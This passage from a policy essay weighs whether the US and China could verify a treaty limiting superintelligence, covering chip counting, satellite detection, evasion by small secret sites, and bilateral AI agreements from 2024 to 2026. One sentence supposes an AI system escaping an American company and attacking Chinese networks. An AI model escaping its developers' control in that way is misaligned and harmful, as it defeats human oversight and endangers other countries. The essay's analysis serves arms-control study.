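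RAND also assumes that the two governments see the risks and rewards the same way. Suppose instead that Washington puts the risk of losing control at 10% and Beijing puts it at 50%. By the figures above, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing would then have to race too, although it would gladly have held back. So neither government can rely on the other to hold back unless both believe in the danger.

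In public, the two governments do not sound equally worried. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins, while the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal has warned of AI that threatens human survival. American officials may be more worried than they admit, and Chinese leaders less worried than the journal suggests. But Aschenbrenner's claim that governments will see the prize as soon as they see the danger fits the American side reasonably well, though if anything American officials seem to have seen the prize first.

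### What inspectors could count

Katzke and Futerman borrow two tests from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to examine more if the uses look alike, and they learn more of what their hosts want to keep secret if the technology is everywhere.

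AI in general fails both tests, but Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would pass them, because building it would take the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on it. They suggest keeping those data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Companies already use AI to help build its successors, and they can use a large data centre to answer customers' questions in the morning and run training experiments at night. An agreement would therefore require tracking several things at once.

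Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave the production line. Chips already in use are harder to count, since some have been smuggled and others have changed hands. If the two countries had ten million chips between them, an inventory that missed 1% would leave 100,000 uncounted, enough for a very large cluster.

Satellites can pick out the largest data centres, since one with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. But satellite images give only a rough idea of what is inside, as the estimates for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia show.

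Inspectors could check a large training run if the developer saved copies of the model at intervals. They could then rerun a few stretches of the training to see whether the developer's records were true. Special features in the chips could also log how long each chip worked and which others it was connected to. These methods would cover only declared chips, and engineers would still need to build and test equipment that both governments trusted.

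Whistleblowers and outside auditors could also help. No single method has to catch everything, because a large secret project leaves many traces. If it needed 20 sites and each had an independent 10% chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. A project that needed only one site would have a 90% chance of going undetected that year.

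Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten the inspected country's security. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how to attack it or how to train a better model. Katzke and Futerman answer that governments would accept some of this risk to avoid something worse. That seems right if governments fear losing control of AI more than they fear losing the race, but unlikely otherwise.

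### What inspectors would miss

Satellites cannot detect an algorithm, and a researcher can carry an important idea in their head or pass it on in a phone call. Inspectors could not search every laptop, and a finished model's weights fit on a few hard drives.

Better algorithms also undermine limits on computing power. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. A site with 1,200 H100s would draw under two megawatts and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that such improvements, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

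Algorithms might improve more slowly under a treaty, because researchers test their ideas on the chips the treaty would limit. The two governments could also lower the permitted size of a training run each year. Neither limit would work indefinitely if research continued in secret.

A temporary agreement avoids much of this problem. At the old rate of progress, the number of chips needed for a given run would fall by a factor of only about 1.7 during a six-month pause, so monitoring could still focus on large sites. If both countries paused at once, neither would lose ground to the other. They would still need to agree on when to start, which is hard while one is several months ahead, and on what each could do during the pause.

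The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Abraham and colleagues cite as a case of rivals restraining themselves for fear of shared harm, had no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet scientists assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had ended its own programme in 1969. In a trust dilemma, that false belief is enough to wreck an agreement, even if both sides would have preferred to keep it.

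### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have talked about AI since 2024, but they have not agreed to limit its development.

| Date and place | Result | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials discussed AI risks, without a joint statement | Nothing promised |
| November 2024, Lima | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Very little, because launch procedures are secret |
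| September 2026, Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Whether officials meet |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | An understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Very little, because it depends on software and orders |

The Geneva meeting was the first that the two governments had devoted to AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

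The Lima statement six months later addressed a real danger, but it was easier to make than a limit on AI would be, because neither government wanted to let a computer launch its missiles and so neither gave up anything it wanted. Other nuclear powers may not show even this restraint. Rendall and colleagues warn that automation might appeal to a weaker nuclear power that is losing ground, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was built to launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership was destroyed.

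The September agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, so the White House's wording does not mean that the two countries have begun negotiating over superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense. According to *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits.

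If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might take it for an act of war, and a quick warning through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel would also fail if one side didn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two countries also promised at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

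The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Shared testing methods would help with a later treaty, because the two governments cannot limit dangerous abilities until they agree on how to measure them. However, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

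Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days after Bessent's speech. According to Bessent, as reported by AsiaOne, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign in advance, and "major" leaves room for smaller operations with no human in charge.

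The understanding also leaves both countries free to build more capable AI. Bessent said in an interview that competition would not affect the understanding, and that American companies had to keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

During the Cold War, small agreements were sometimes followed quickly by larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and agreed to ban most nuclear tests less than two months later, though negotiators had already spent years on the ban. Limits on the weapons themselves took longer. By The Nation's account, President Johnson called for talks in 1967, and they produced their first treaty in 1972. If talks that began in September 2026 took as long, they would produce a treaty in 2031, after the date by which Aschenbrenner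 expected superintelligence. A serious scare could speed them up, as the Cuban missile crisis sped up the hotline agreement, which came within eight months.
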